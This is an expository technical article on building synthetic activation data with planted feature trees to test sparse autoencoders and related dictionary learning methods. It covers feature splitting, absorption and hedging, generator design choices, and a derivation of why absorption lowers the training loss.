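# Synthetic activations with planted feature hierarchies for comparing dictionary learning methods

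## Sparse autoencoders and features that form trees

Dictionary learning methods describe data as sums of a few elements from a large dictionary, which is learned from the data alone. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use these methods, mostly sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to split a language model's internal state into separate concepts. Concepts form hierarchies, with narrower concepts beneath broader ones, and SAEs have trouble with these hierarchies. To measure this problem and see whether other methods have less of it, researchers generate artificial data from a tree of concepts they chose, train each method on the data, and check how much of the tree it recovers.

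### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and the next layer works from that list. An activation with D numbers is a point in D-dimensional space. A single number in the list rarely means much on its own. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

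The usual assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in this space, which need not line up with its axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite an early result on word vectors in support: subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the one for "woman", and the result lands near "queen". On this assumption an activation is a weighted sum,

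$$a = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is a vector of length one, the direction of feature $i$, and $c_i$ is the strength with which the feature fires, zero if the concept is absent. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. On any one token most of the $c_i$ are zero, since most concepts have nothing to do with most words.

A space of D dimensions holds only D directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. It can do so if the directions overlap a little, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with D. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, where one feature firing looks like several others firing faintly, but rare features seldom fire at the same time. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network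 to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features fired all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

### The autoencoder

An SAE tries to run the sum backwards. Given only $a$, it has to find which features fired and how strongly, without knowing the directions beforehand. It is a network with one hidden layer, whose L hidden units go by the name of latents, and L is usually much larger than D. (Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.) Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write the encoder and decoder as

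$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activation into a list $f$ of latent activations, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining latents. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one latent, and ideally it matches the direction of one feature, which is something the network represents or an experimenter planted. A latent is a unit of the trained SAE and may not match any feature.

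Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(f) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty, and the optional third term revives latents that never fire. The first two terms conflict because a dictionary of fixed size generally needs more active latents to give a better reconstruction.

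SAEs differ mainly in how they keep $f$ sparse. The L1 SAE sets $S$ to the sum of the latent activations, which gives a smooth gradient for training but also shrinks the activations of latents that should fire strongly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies the TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so one input may use a single latent and another more than 80. The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents.

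The L0 is the average number of latents active per input. All four designs are flat, meaning they keep L0 low without regard to which latents are general and which are specific.

### Parents, children and three ways to go wrong

Two features form a hierarchy when the child implies the parent, meaning the parent fires on every input where the child fires. In the standard example, from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), the token "short" implies "starts with S". The reverse is not true, because many other words start with S. When a parent has several children, and those children have children of their own, the features form a tree.

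Real concepts don't always fit a tree. "Short" is also an adjective, which would give it a second parent. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of increasing size and saw latents merge as well as divide from one size to the next. They called the structure more complex than a tree. A tree is therefore a deliberate simplification, but it keeps the one-way dependence that causes flat SAEs the most trouble.

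In feature splitting, the oldest known complication, a larger SAE has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single latent for a concept. Bricken and colleagues, who coined the term, found this with base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, and their SAE with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text.

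Researchers disagree about whether splitting is harmful. The absorption paper treats it as mostly benign, because when a "starts with L" latent splits into uppercase and lowercase versions, both are still interpretable. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a loss. After a "punctuation mark" latent splits into commas, periods and question marks, no latent represents punctuation in general, although the language model may well use that concept. A test with a planted tree has to count this as a loss too, because the parent is one of the features the method is supposed to find.

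In absorption, the parent's latent still exists but fails to fire on some tokens that have the parent feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a clear case in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A second latent, specific to the word "short", fired there instead, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off this second latent damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off made no significant difference. So on that word, the child's latent was representing the parent feature as well as its own. In partial absorption, a milder form, the parent's latent fires alongside the child's but too weakly.

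Absorption is a worse problem than splitting because it is hard to detect. Someone who inspects the inputs on which the parent's latent fires will find words starting with S and conclude that the latent tracks words starting with S. Those inputs don't show which words starting with S the latent misses.

Hedging, by contrast, occurs when an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own. The SAE then lowers its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features into one latent. If it has a latent for the parent but none for the child, the parent's latent points mostly along the parent's direction, with some of the child's mixed in. A strict hierarchy is enough to produce hedging, but any correlation between features can do it. If the correlation is negative, the latent picks up a component pointing away from the other feature.

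| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's latent | gives way to narrower latents | stays, but is silent or weak when certain children fire | stays, with part of another feature's direction mixed in |
| Driving force | pressure for sparsity, given spare latents | pressure for sparsity | pressure to reconstruct, with too few latents |
| With a wider SAE | more of it | more of it | less of it |

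As the bottom row shows, widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. No width seems to avoid both problems. When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging on two small language models, it fell steeply as they added latents but was still present at 65,536, the widest SAE they tried.

### Why plant a tree

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, and researchers have not settled what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third but admitted that it is slightly circular.

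Reconstruction error cannot replace the missing list. An SAE that has absorbed "starts with S" into "short" reconstructs the activation as well as one that keeps them apart, but uses one latent instead of two, so it scores better on the training objective. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for whether their SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. They instead relied on reading examples by hand, counting how often latents fire, watching the reconstruction error, and testing on toy models with known answers, which they describe as crucial to their early progress.

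For a few concepts, the right answers are known in real models too. The absorption paper studied spelling because anyone can look up which letter a token starts with. But most concepts have no labels, including those safety researchers most want to detect, such as deception. Some benchmarks combine several indirect measures on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), whose *SynthSAEBench* is a large synthetic benchmark, argue that those benchmarks' scores vary too much from run to run to separate small improvements from noise.

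With a planted tree, the experimenter knows the direction of every feature and can measure the angle between a latent and the feature it should match. The experimenter also knows which features fired on each input, which matters more for absorption. An inactive parent latent is an error only if the parent feature fired, and on a language model there is often no way to tell whether it did. The experimenter can also control the difficulty by adding features until they crowd the space, making some of them rare, deepening the tree, or removing the hierarchy. If everything else stays the same when the hierarchy is removed, the comparison lets a researcher attribute a failure to the hierarchy.

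In such tests, failing to recover a planted tree is stronger evidence against a method than recovering one is evidence for it. The tests are easy in one respect, because the data satisfy the assumption of linear directions by construction, and real activations may not.

### From random dictionaries to hierarchies

The practice is older than the interest in language models. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, asked when a known dictionary can be recovered from data generated with it, by searching for the dictionary that gives the smallest L1 norm. They drew the coefficients from a Bernoulli-Gaussian model, which *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) defines compactly as

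$$X = \Omega \odot R$$

Each entry of $\Omega$ is 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, which determines whether an element takes part. Each entry of $R$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and determines how strongly the element takes part. The symbol between them means entry-by-entry multiplication. Gribonval and Schnass proved that for K elements, on the order of K log K samples suffice to make the true dictionary a local minimum of the search with high probability. Earlier guarantees had needed combinatorially many samples. The dictionary can be recovered only up to the order and sign of its elements, since the data don't determine either.

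Their theorem covers dictionaries with exactly as many elements as dimensions, provided the elements do not overlap too much, so it does not cover superposition. The coins are also independent, so no element in this model can be the parent of another.

Elhage and colleagues introduced superposition to this line of work by asking how a network would store synthetic features. They used synthetic features because there is no ground truth for the features of real networks, which is still the reason for using them. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Later in 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI alignment company, asked whether an SAE could recover such features. They planted twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, made some features more frequent than others, correlated their firings, and trained an L1 SAE on the result. To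 their mild surprise, it recovered the planted directions almost completely, as long as the L1 penalty lay within a nearly tenfold range. With too weak a penalty, the SAE could still reconstruct the data well while missing the features, an early sign that good reconstruction does not guarantee feature recovery.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) planted only four features, at right angles in 50 dimensions, and gave the SAE exactly four latents. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they fired independently. The researchers then changed one rule, so that the second feature could fire only when the first did, and the SAE absorbed the first feature (the parent) into the second (the child). The setup had no superposition and no shortage of latents, which leaves the hierarchy as the cause. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. In a follow-up post, *Toy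 Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the same team put ten features in nine dimensions and found absorption there too. In 2025, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues extended the four-feature design to a proper tree to test a new kind of SAE.

Planted trees now serve to compare four kinds of method:

- Flat SAEs, meaning the L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs, treat all latents alike and provide the baseline.
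- Nested SAEs, or Matryoshka SAEs, train several prefixes of the list of latents at once, so that the first m latents have to reconstruct the input without help from the rest.
- Tree-constrained dictionaries use a penalty or a gate so that a child latent can be active only together with its assigned parent.
- Matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) pick latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over.

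## Building a data generator with a planted tree

A generator is a short program that produces artificial activations and records which planted features fired in each one, and how strongly, as ground truth for later evaluation. The most complete published generator is in SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. It fixes the feature directions once, at the start. Then, for each activation, it selects which features fire, switches off children whose parent did not fire, chooses between mutually exclusive siblings, sets the strengths, and adds up the scaled directions. Most smaller generators follow the same steps but skip or simplify some of them.

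### Directions

The simplest way to get a direction is to draw D numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length:

$$d_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}, \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_D)$$

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, measures how much they overlap, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they coincide. For two random directions in $D$ dimensions, its typical size is $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is about 0.04 in 768 dimensions but 0.22 in 20. Small generators therefore set the angles explicitly. If there are no more features than dimensions, they can make every pair exactly orthogonal with a QR decomposition, a standard routine that turns a random matrix into one with perpendicular columns.

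With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduce it by gradient descent on

$$\mathcal{L}_{ortho} = \sum_{i \neq j} (d_i^\top d_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_i (\|d_i\|_2 - 1)^2$$

and then rescale every vector to length one. The first sum penalises overlap, and the second keeps the lengths near one during the descent. In a large space random directions are nearly orthogonal already, so the procedure changes little.

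One measure of crowding in a space is each feature's largest overlap with any other feature, averaged over all features. It falls as $1/\sqrt{D}$ but grows only as $\sqrt{\ln N}$, where D is the dimension of the space and N is the number of features. With 16,384 features, halving the dimension raises it by about 41%, while doubling the number of features raises it by about 4%. Shrinking the space is therefore a more effective way to increase superposition than adding features.

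It is also possible to plant overlap between chosen features. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, start from orthogonal directions and mix into each one a little of its siblings, the features with the same parent:

$$d_i \leftarrow (1 - \varepsilon)\, d_i + \varepsilon \sum_{j \neq i} d_j$$

They then rescale each vector to length one and tune $\varepsilon$ to get the overlap they want. For three siblings, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.13 gives a cosine similarity of 0.3. Parent and child stay orthogonal because the sum contains only siblings. The team calls this arrangement conditional orthogonality and cites earlier work that found a similar pattern in neural networks, where parent and child concepts tended to be orthogonal while concepts on the same level overlapped.

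### Which features fire

If features fire independently, the program tosses a weighted coin for each one: $z_i = 1$ with probability $p_i$, and 0 otherwise. Concepts in real text tend to occur together, though, and a generator can imitate this with a Gaussian copula, a method for correlating events without changing how often each one happens. The program draws one normally distributed number per feature, with correlations between the numbers, and lets a feature fire if its number exceeds a threshold:

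$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad \tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i), \qquad z_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > \tau_i]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so a standard normal draw exceeds $\tau_i$ with probability $p_i$. The threshold is 1.64 for a feature that fires on 5% of inputs and 0.84 for one that fires on 20%. The matrix $\Sigma$ affects only which features exceed their thresholds together. Two independent features that each fire on 5% of inputs fire together on 0.25%. If their normal draws have a correlation of 0.5, they fire together on about 1.2%, and each still fires on 5%.

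A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features has 268 million entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid it by building the correlations from a small number r of shared factors:

$$\Sigma = FF^\top + \mathrm{diag}(\delta), \qquad \delta_i = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{r} F_{ij}^2$$

$$g = F\epsilon + \sqrt{\delta} \odot \eta, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_r), \quad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_N)$$

Each entry of $\epsilon$ acts like a hidden topic of the input, making some features more likely and others less likely. Each feature also has its own entry of $\eta$, which $\delta$ scales so that every $g_i$ keeps a variance of one. The program fills $F$ with normal draws multiplied by a scale $s$, which sets the strength of the correlations. Since the draws can have either sign, about half the pairs of features are negatively correlated. If the shared part leaves any feature with less than 0.01 of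 variance from $\eta$, the program shrinks all of $F$.

By default, the rates follow a Zipfian distribution, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ within fixed limits, because concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. Unequal rates make the task harder because rare features give an SAE few examples to learn from and frequent ones dominate the reconstruction error.

### Gates, exclusive siblings and firing rates

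Up to this point nothing stops a child from firing without its parent. The gate removes such cases:

$$c_{child} \leftarrow c_{child} \cdot \mathbf{1}[c_{parent} > 0]$$

The program has already drawn a provisional strength $c_i$ for every firing feature, and the gate sets a child's strength to zero if its parent's is zero. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) gets the same result by assigning a probability to each edge of the tree and sampling a child only when its parent is present. A feature's overall firing rate is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root.

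An optional second rule makes sibling features mutually exclusive, so that at most one fires at a time. For example, an animal may be a dog or a bird but not both. When several exclusive siblings would fire at once, SynthSAEBench picks one at random and switches the others off. Applying both rules level by level from the top is safest, because switching off a sibling then switches off its children too.

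Both rules lower the firing rates, which can confound a comparison. Suppose a child fires on 5% of inputs without the gate and on about 1% with it. If an SAE then fails to find the child, the cause could be either the hierarchy or the child's rarity. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem in their absorption experiment by keeping the child at 5% of all inputs in both conditions. With a parent that fires on 25% of inputs, the gated child has to fire on one in five of those inputs.

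In a large tree, the program has to make this adjustment automatically. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso sample child i of parent P at a corrected rate

$$\tilde{p}_i = p_i \cdot \frac{1}{p_P} \cdot \left(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_P}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the exclusive siblings of i. The factor $1/p_P$ makes up for the inputs on which the gate is closed. Deeper in the tree a child still needs only its immediate parent's rate, since the parent has its own correction. The factor in brackets makes up for lost draws between siblings, and the sum inside it is the expected number of competitors when the parent fires.

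The correction for exclusion is approximate. Suppose three exclusive siblings should each fire on 20% of the parent's firings. If the program samples each at 20%, the probability that it samples at least one is $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$. It then keeps exactly one, so each sibling fires on 0.488/3, or about 16%, of the parent's firings. The correction raises the sampling rate to $0.2 \times (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.28$. The probability of sampling at least one becomes $1 - 0.72^3 = 0.627$, and each sibling fires on about 21%. This is too high because the formula assumes that every competing sibling causes a child to be dropped, although a child with one competitor is still kept half the time. A sampling rate of 26.3% would give 20%.

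The correction hardly helps for rarer siblings. If each should fire on 2% of the parent's firings, the uncorrected rate is 1.96% and the corrected rate is 2.04%, so the error changes sign but not size. An error that small is harmless, but errors can add up over several levels, and correlations between siblings shift the rates further because the formula assumes they are independent. Users of such a generator should count the actual firings in a large sample instead of trusting the specified rates.

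A cleaner method for small trees is to make a single draw whenever the parent fires, which selects one of the children or none. In the example, the probabilities are 20% for each of the three children and 40% for none. The rates are then exact, but the siblings' firings no longer come from the copula. With any method, a child can't fire more often than its parent, and the rates of exclusive siblings can't add up to more than the parent's rate.

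### Strengths and the sum

When a feature fires, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw its strength from a rectified Gaussian, a normal distribution with negative values set to zero:

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

When $\sigma_i$ is small compared with $\mu_i$, the rectification almost never matters, but at $\sigma_i = 2\mu_i$ it sets 31% of firings to zero. Because the gate depends on the parent's strength, zeroing a parent also turns off its children on that input, and the tree's firing rates fall below the specified ones.

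A child's strength may also depend on its parent's. The idea is that a "golden retriever" feature should fire more strongly when the "dog" feature does. With parent-scaled magnitudes, the program multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength relative to its mean $\bar{\mu}_{parent}$:

$$c_{child} \leftarrow c_{child} \cdot \frac{c_{parent}}{\bar{\mu}_{parent}}$$

Dividing by the mean keeps the child's average strength about the same as without scaling. The program applies this scaling after the gate and mutual exclusion. It then multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results and optionally adds a constant offset $b$.

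In a made-up example that combines these steps, an "animal" feature fires on 20% of inputs and has three mutually exclusive children, "dog", "bird" and "fish", with the rates given above.

1. The program draws 1.10 for "animal", which exceeds the threshold of 0.84, so the feature fires.
2. The children's sampling rate of 28% corresponds to a threshold of 0.58. The program draws 0.90 for "dog", −0.20 for "bird" and 0.71 for "fish", so "dog" and "fish" would both fire.
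3. The gate is open because "animal" fires. A random choice between "dog" and "fish" keeps "dog".
4. All four features have a mean strength of 1.5. "Animal" gets 1.8 and "dog" gets 1.4, which parent scaling raises to 1.4 × 1.8/1.5 = 1.68.
5. The activation is 1.8 times the direction of "animal" plus 1.68 times the direction of "dog", plus the offset and whatever other features fired.

The answer key has to contain these final strengths because "fish" is present in the original draws $z_i$ even though it contributes nothing to the activation.

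### The generators in use

The smallest design is the absorption experiment by Chanin and colleagues, which has four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. The parent feature fires on 25% of inputs, while its child and two independent features fire on 5% each, always with strength 1.0. On average, 0.4 features are active per input, and about two thirds of inputs have no active features.

A BatchTopK SAE fails to learn the right features if k is too large relative to the number of latents, so the four-feature design suits it poorly. To test one, the team planted 12 orthogonal features instead. The parent fires on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of the parent's firings, and the other ten on 15% of inputs each. The expected number of active features is 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14, close to the SAE's k of 2. The team also tried two variants of the four-feature design. In one, the parent's strength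 varies. In the other, the child fires without its parent 5% of the time, so the hierarchy is no longer strict.

Nabeshima's post introduced trees with several siblings. The features have orthogonal directions in 30 dimensions and strengths close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The root is always on and doesn't count as a feature. A root with its own direction would only shift every activation by the same amount, like the offset $b$. Bussmann and colleagues adapted the design to 20 dimensions and trained SAEs on it with 20 latents, one per feature.

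Costa and colleagues took over this tree and described it in more detail. Eleven features sit at the top level. Eight of them have no children and fire on 5% of inputs each. The other three fire on 20% each and have three children apiece, and each child fires on 20% of its parent's firings. Strengths have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The expected number of active features is therefore

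$$8 \times 0.05 + 3 \times 0.2 + 9 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.36$$

which is the L0 that the paper gives its SAEs as a target. Bussmann and colleagues used a target of 1.2338 for theirs, so the two papers draw the same tree but don't sample it at the same rates, and their numbers are not directly comparable.

Costa and colleagues' description is also ambiguous about whether the top-level features exclude one another. The top-level rates add up to exactly 1, so under exclusion exactly one of these features fires on every input, and the input has either one active feature (64% of the time) or two (36%). But the paper also says that the eight childless features are "independently activated". If the top-level features were independent, about 34% of inputs would be empty and others would have three or more active features. The expected L0 is the same under both readings, so it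 can't distinguish them. The paper's statement that every input has one or two active features settles the question, because it is true only under exclusion. The team's released code is still worth checking before reproducing the data, since the choice changes the distribution considerably.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, build the hierarchy into the directions. They take a parent direction $v$ and K residual directions $r_i$, all at right angles and of length one, and define each child as the parent plus a residual:

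$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

Each child fires independently with probability p. If k children are active, the activation is their sum,

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} (v + \alpha r_i) = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i \in A} r_i$$

where A is the set of active children. The parent has no coin of its own. It appears whenever any child does, its strength equals the number of active children, and it never appears alone. In a normal tree, two active children still come with one copy of the parent, and here they come with two. The parent also dominates the data. With eight children, p = 0.3 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, settings that the team used, an input that contains a given child has an average parent strength of 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, while each residual has a strength of 0.5.

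The team also uses "absorption" in almost the reverse of its usual sense, to mean that a single parent direction replaces all the children in the dictionary.

SynthSAEBench extends the simple tree to a forest of separate trees, alongside features that belong to no tree. Each parent can have its own settings for exclusion and parent scaling. The released benchmark plants 16,384 features.

| | Four features | 20-feature tree | Parent plus residual | Forest |
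|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by | Chanin and colleagues | Costa and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
| Dimensions | 50 | 20 | 64 | any number |
| Parent and child directions | orthogonal | orthogonal | overlapping, since the child contains the parent | random, nearly orthogonal |
| Siblings | none, a single child | exclusive | independent | exclusive or not, for each parent |
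| Parent's strength | 1.0 | normal, mean 1.5 | number of active children | rectified Gaussian |
| Share of parent's firings without a child | 80% | 40% | 0% | depends on the rates |

### What each choice makes easier or harder

Orthogonal directions are the easy case because a latent that points along a feature measures its strength without interference from the others. Superposition therefore can't explain a failure, which makes the cause easier to find. But success on orthogonal directions gives little evidence that a method can handle overlapping ones, where weak firings are hard to distinguish from interference. Overlap between siblings adds another difficulty, since the siblings share a component that appears and disappears with their parent and is easy to mistake for part of it.

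Orthogonality between levels also favours some methods. Matching pursuit SAEs subtract what one latent has explained before they choose the next, which works best if a child's direction is orthogonal to its parent's. Costa and colleagues designed their MP-SAE and their version of the tree around conditional orthogonality, and they present the method as suited to this kind of structure, not as a better SAE in general. A fair comparison should therefore include some trees in which parent and child directions overlap.

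If a parent and child always fire at a strength of 1.0, their sum always points in the same direction, so an SAE can absorb the parent and still reconstruct both perfectly with one latent along that direction. When the strengths vary independently, a single latent can't match the changing ratio, so an SAE that has absorbed the parent must either leave some error or fire the parent's latent weakly as a correction. Chanin and colleagues found the second outcome, partial absorption, when they varied the parent's strength. The strengths in the 20-feature tree vary too little to discourage absorption much. On an input with a parent and a child, one latent that points midway between their directions misses only about 1.4% of the activation's squared length.

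Parent scaling has the opposite effect. If the child's strength has no variation of its own, it is exactly proportional to the parent's, and one latent is again enough for both. Adding parent scaling for realism therefore also makes the parent harder to recover. When strengths vary very widely, the weakest firings cannot be distinguished from interference from other features.

A child's strength relative to its parent's matters just as much. In the discussion under Nabeshima's post, one participant pointed out that a feature's share of the reconstruction error depends on its rate times its squared strength. By this measure, a parent with rate 0.3 and strength 2 scores 1.2, and a child with rate 0.15 and strength 10 scores 15. The participant expected an SAE to learn such a child first and merge the parent into it, even with nested training. The standard trees don't test this case. In the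 20-feature tree, a parent scores 0.46 and each of its children 0.09, so the parent also matters more for reconstruction, and a method that only learns features with high scores first will appear to respect the hierarchy.

Exclusive siblings simplify the data but increase the pressure towards absorption. Under exclusion, the 20-feature tree can produce only 20 combinations of active features: eight childless features alone, three parents alone, and nine parent-child pairs. An SAE with 20 latents could give each combination its own latent and use one latent per input instead of an average of 1.36. The nine latents for pairs would each contain a parent's direction, and the parents' own latents would be inactive whenever a child was active.

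This solution works less well when siblings can fire together. If two children's latents each contain the parent's direction and both children fire, the reconstruction contains the parent twice, while the activation contains it once. The SAE has to correct this error, so keeping the parent in its own latent becomes a better option. This error doesn't occur in the HiPACE generator, even though siblings fire independently, because the activation contains one copy of the parent per child. The k child directions therefore add up to the activation exactly.

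Correlations outside the tree matter mainly for narrow SAEs, where they cause the hedging that Chanin and colleagues described. Exclusion makes siblings negatively correlated, so a narrow SAE can mix up siblings even if $\Sigma$ contains no correlations.

Finally, a parent is easier to recover if it sometimes fires alone. Those inputs contain the parent's direction without a child's, so a dictionary needs some latent to reconstruct them. Absorption can still occur on the other inputs. In the four-feature design, the parent is alone on 80% of its firings, but its latent still stays off when the child fires. Without any parent-only inputs, the data may not determine whether a parent exists. In the HiPACE generator, the K child directions explain every input exactly with k active latents, while a dictionary made of the parent and the residuals needs k + 1, so it is hard to count it as an error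 when a sparse method returns only the children.

If the parent fires alone only rarely, people can still disagree about what an SAE should learn. In another exchange under Nabeshima's post, participants considered a parent with two exclusive children, each present on 40% of the parent's firings. The inputs then form three clusters, one for each child together with the parent and a smaller one for the parent alone. One participant thought that a latent for "any of these three clusters" would be reasonable. Such a latent would point partly towards the children. Another replied that an SAE should learn the true features at least in toy settings, where the experimenter knows them. Scoring against a planted tree assumes the second view, which is easier to defend when the generator makes parents fire alone often.

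## What a flat sparse autoencoder learns from a planted tree

Chanin and colleagues used a four-feature design to show that the smallest possible tree, one parent with one child, is enough to make a flat SAE fail. They trained an L1 SAE on 100 million activations, once without the hierarchy and once with it, and compared every latent's encoder and decoder vectors with the planted directions.

With independent firings, each latent matched one feature in both its encoder and its decoder. With the hierarchy, the two unrelated features again came out perfectly, but the other two latents looked like this:

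| | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | parent minus child | parent |
| Child's latent | child | parent plus child |

A latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the input, with negative results set to zero. The parent's latent has an activation of 1 on an input that contains only the parent, and 1 − 1 = 0 on an input that contains both the parent and the child. When both are present, only the child's latent fires, and its decoder vector contains both features' directions.

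In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the parent's latent fires at 0.99 when the parent fires alone. When the child fires too, the parent's latent is at 0 and the child's is at 1.42. That is close to √2, the length of the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, as expected if the decoder vector also has length one. The reconstruction is almost perfect in both cases, but the parent's latent stays at 0 for one in five of the parent's firings.

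### Why absorption lowers the loss

The team's proof that absorption lowers the loss follows a family of SAEs that runs from no absorption to full absorption as a number δ goes from 0 to 1. Write $d_P$ and $d_C$ for the parent's and the child's directions, which are orthogonal and of length one. The encoder vectors $e$ and decoder vectors $w$ of the two latents are

$$e_P = d_P - \delta d_C, \qquad e_C = d_C$$

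$$w_P = d_P, \qquad w_C = d_C + \delta d_P$$

Only three inputs matter, because the child never fires alone. If neither feature fires, neither latent does. If the parent fires alone, its latent has activation 1, the child's has 0, and the output is $d_P$. If both fire, the parent's latent has activation 1 − δ and the child's has 1, so the output is

$$(1-\delta)\,d_P + (d_C + \delta d_P) = d_P + d_C$$

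The δ cancels, and every SAE in the family reconstructs every input exactly.

The L1 penalty does depend on δ. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features fire and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent fires alone. The activations add up to 2 − δ in the first case and 1 in the second, so the average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

In the four-feature design $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20. The penalty therefore falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

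Part of that saving is an artefact. As δ grows, so does the length of $w_C$, and a longer decoder vector allows a smaller activation for the same output. An SAE free to lengthen its decoder vectors could shrink its L1 penalty towards zero without absorbing anything, which is why L1 SAEs usually fix their length at one. Under that constraint the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1, and the penalty becomes

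$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

This still falls throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1, but only to 0.271. The saving shrinks from 0.05 to 0.029.

With the paper's λ of 0.00003, a reduction of 0.029 lowers the total loss by less than 0.000001. This is still enough to influence what the autoencoder learns, because the reconstruction error is zero for every δ and so doesn't offset the reduction.

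If an SAE instead limits the number of active latents, as TopK and JumpReLU SAEs do, only full absorption makes it sparser. For any δ below 1, the parent's latent still fires when the child is present, even if only weakly, so the average number of active latents stays at 0.30. At δ = 1, the parent's latent no longer fires when the child is present, and the average drops to 0.25.

### Varying strengths and leaky hierarchies

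One of the team's two variants of the design relaxes the fixed strengths, and the other relaxes the strict hierarchy. The activations below come from the paper, except those from the first and last runs, which come from the post.

| Run | Parent feature | Child feature | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strengths, strict hierarchy | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
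| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child has its parent 95% of the time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |
| The same, with a stronger L1 penalty | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.40 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |

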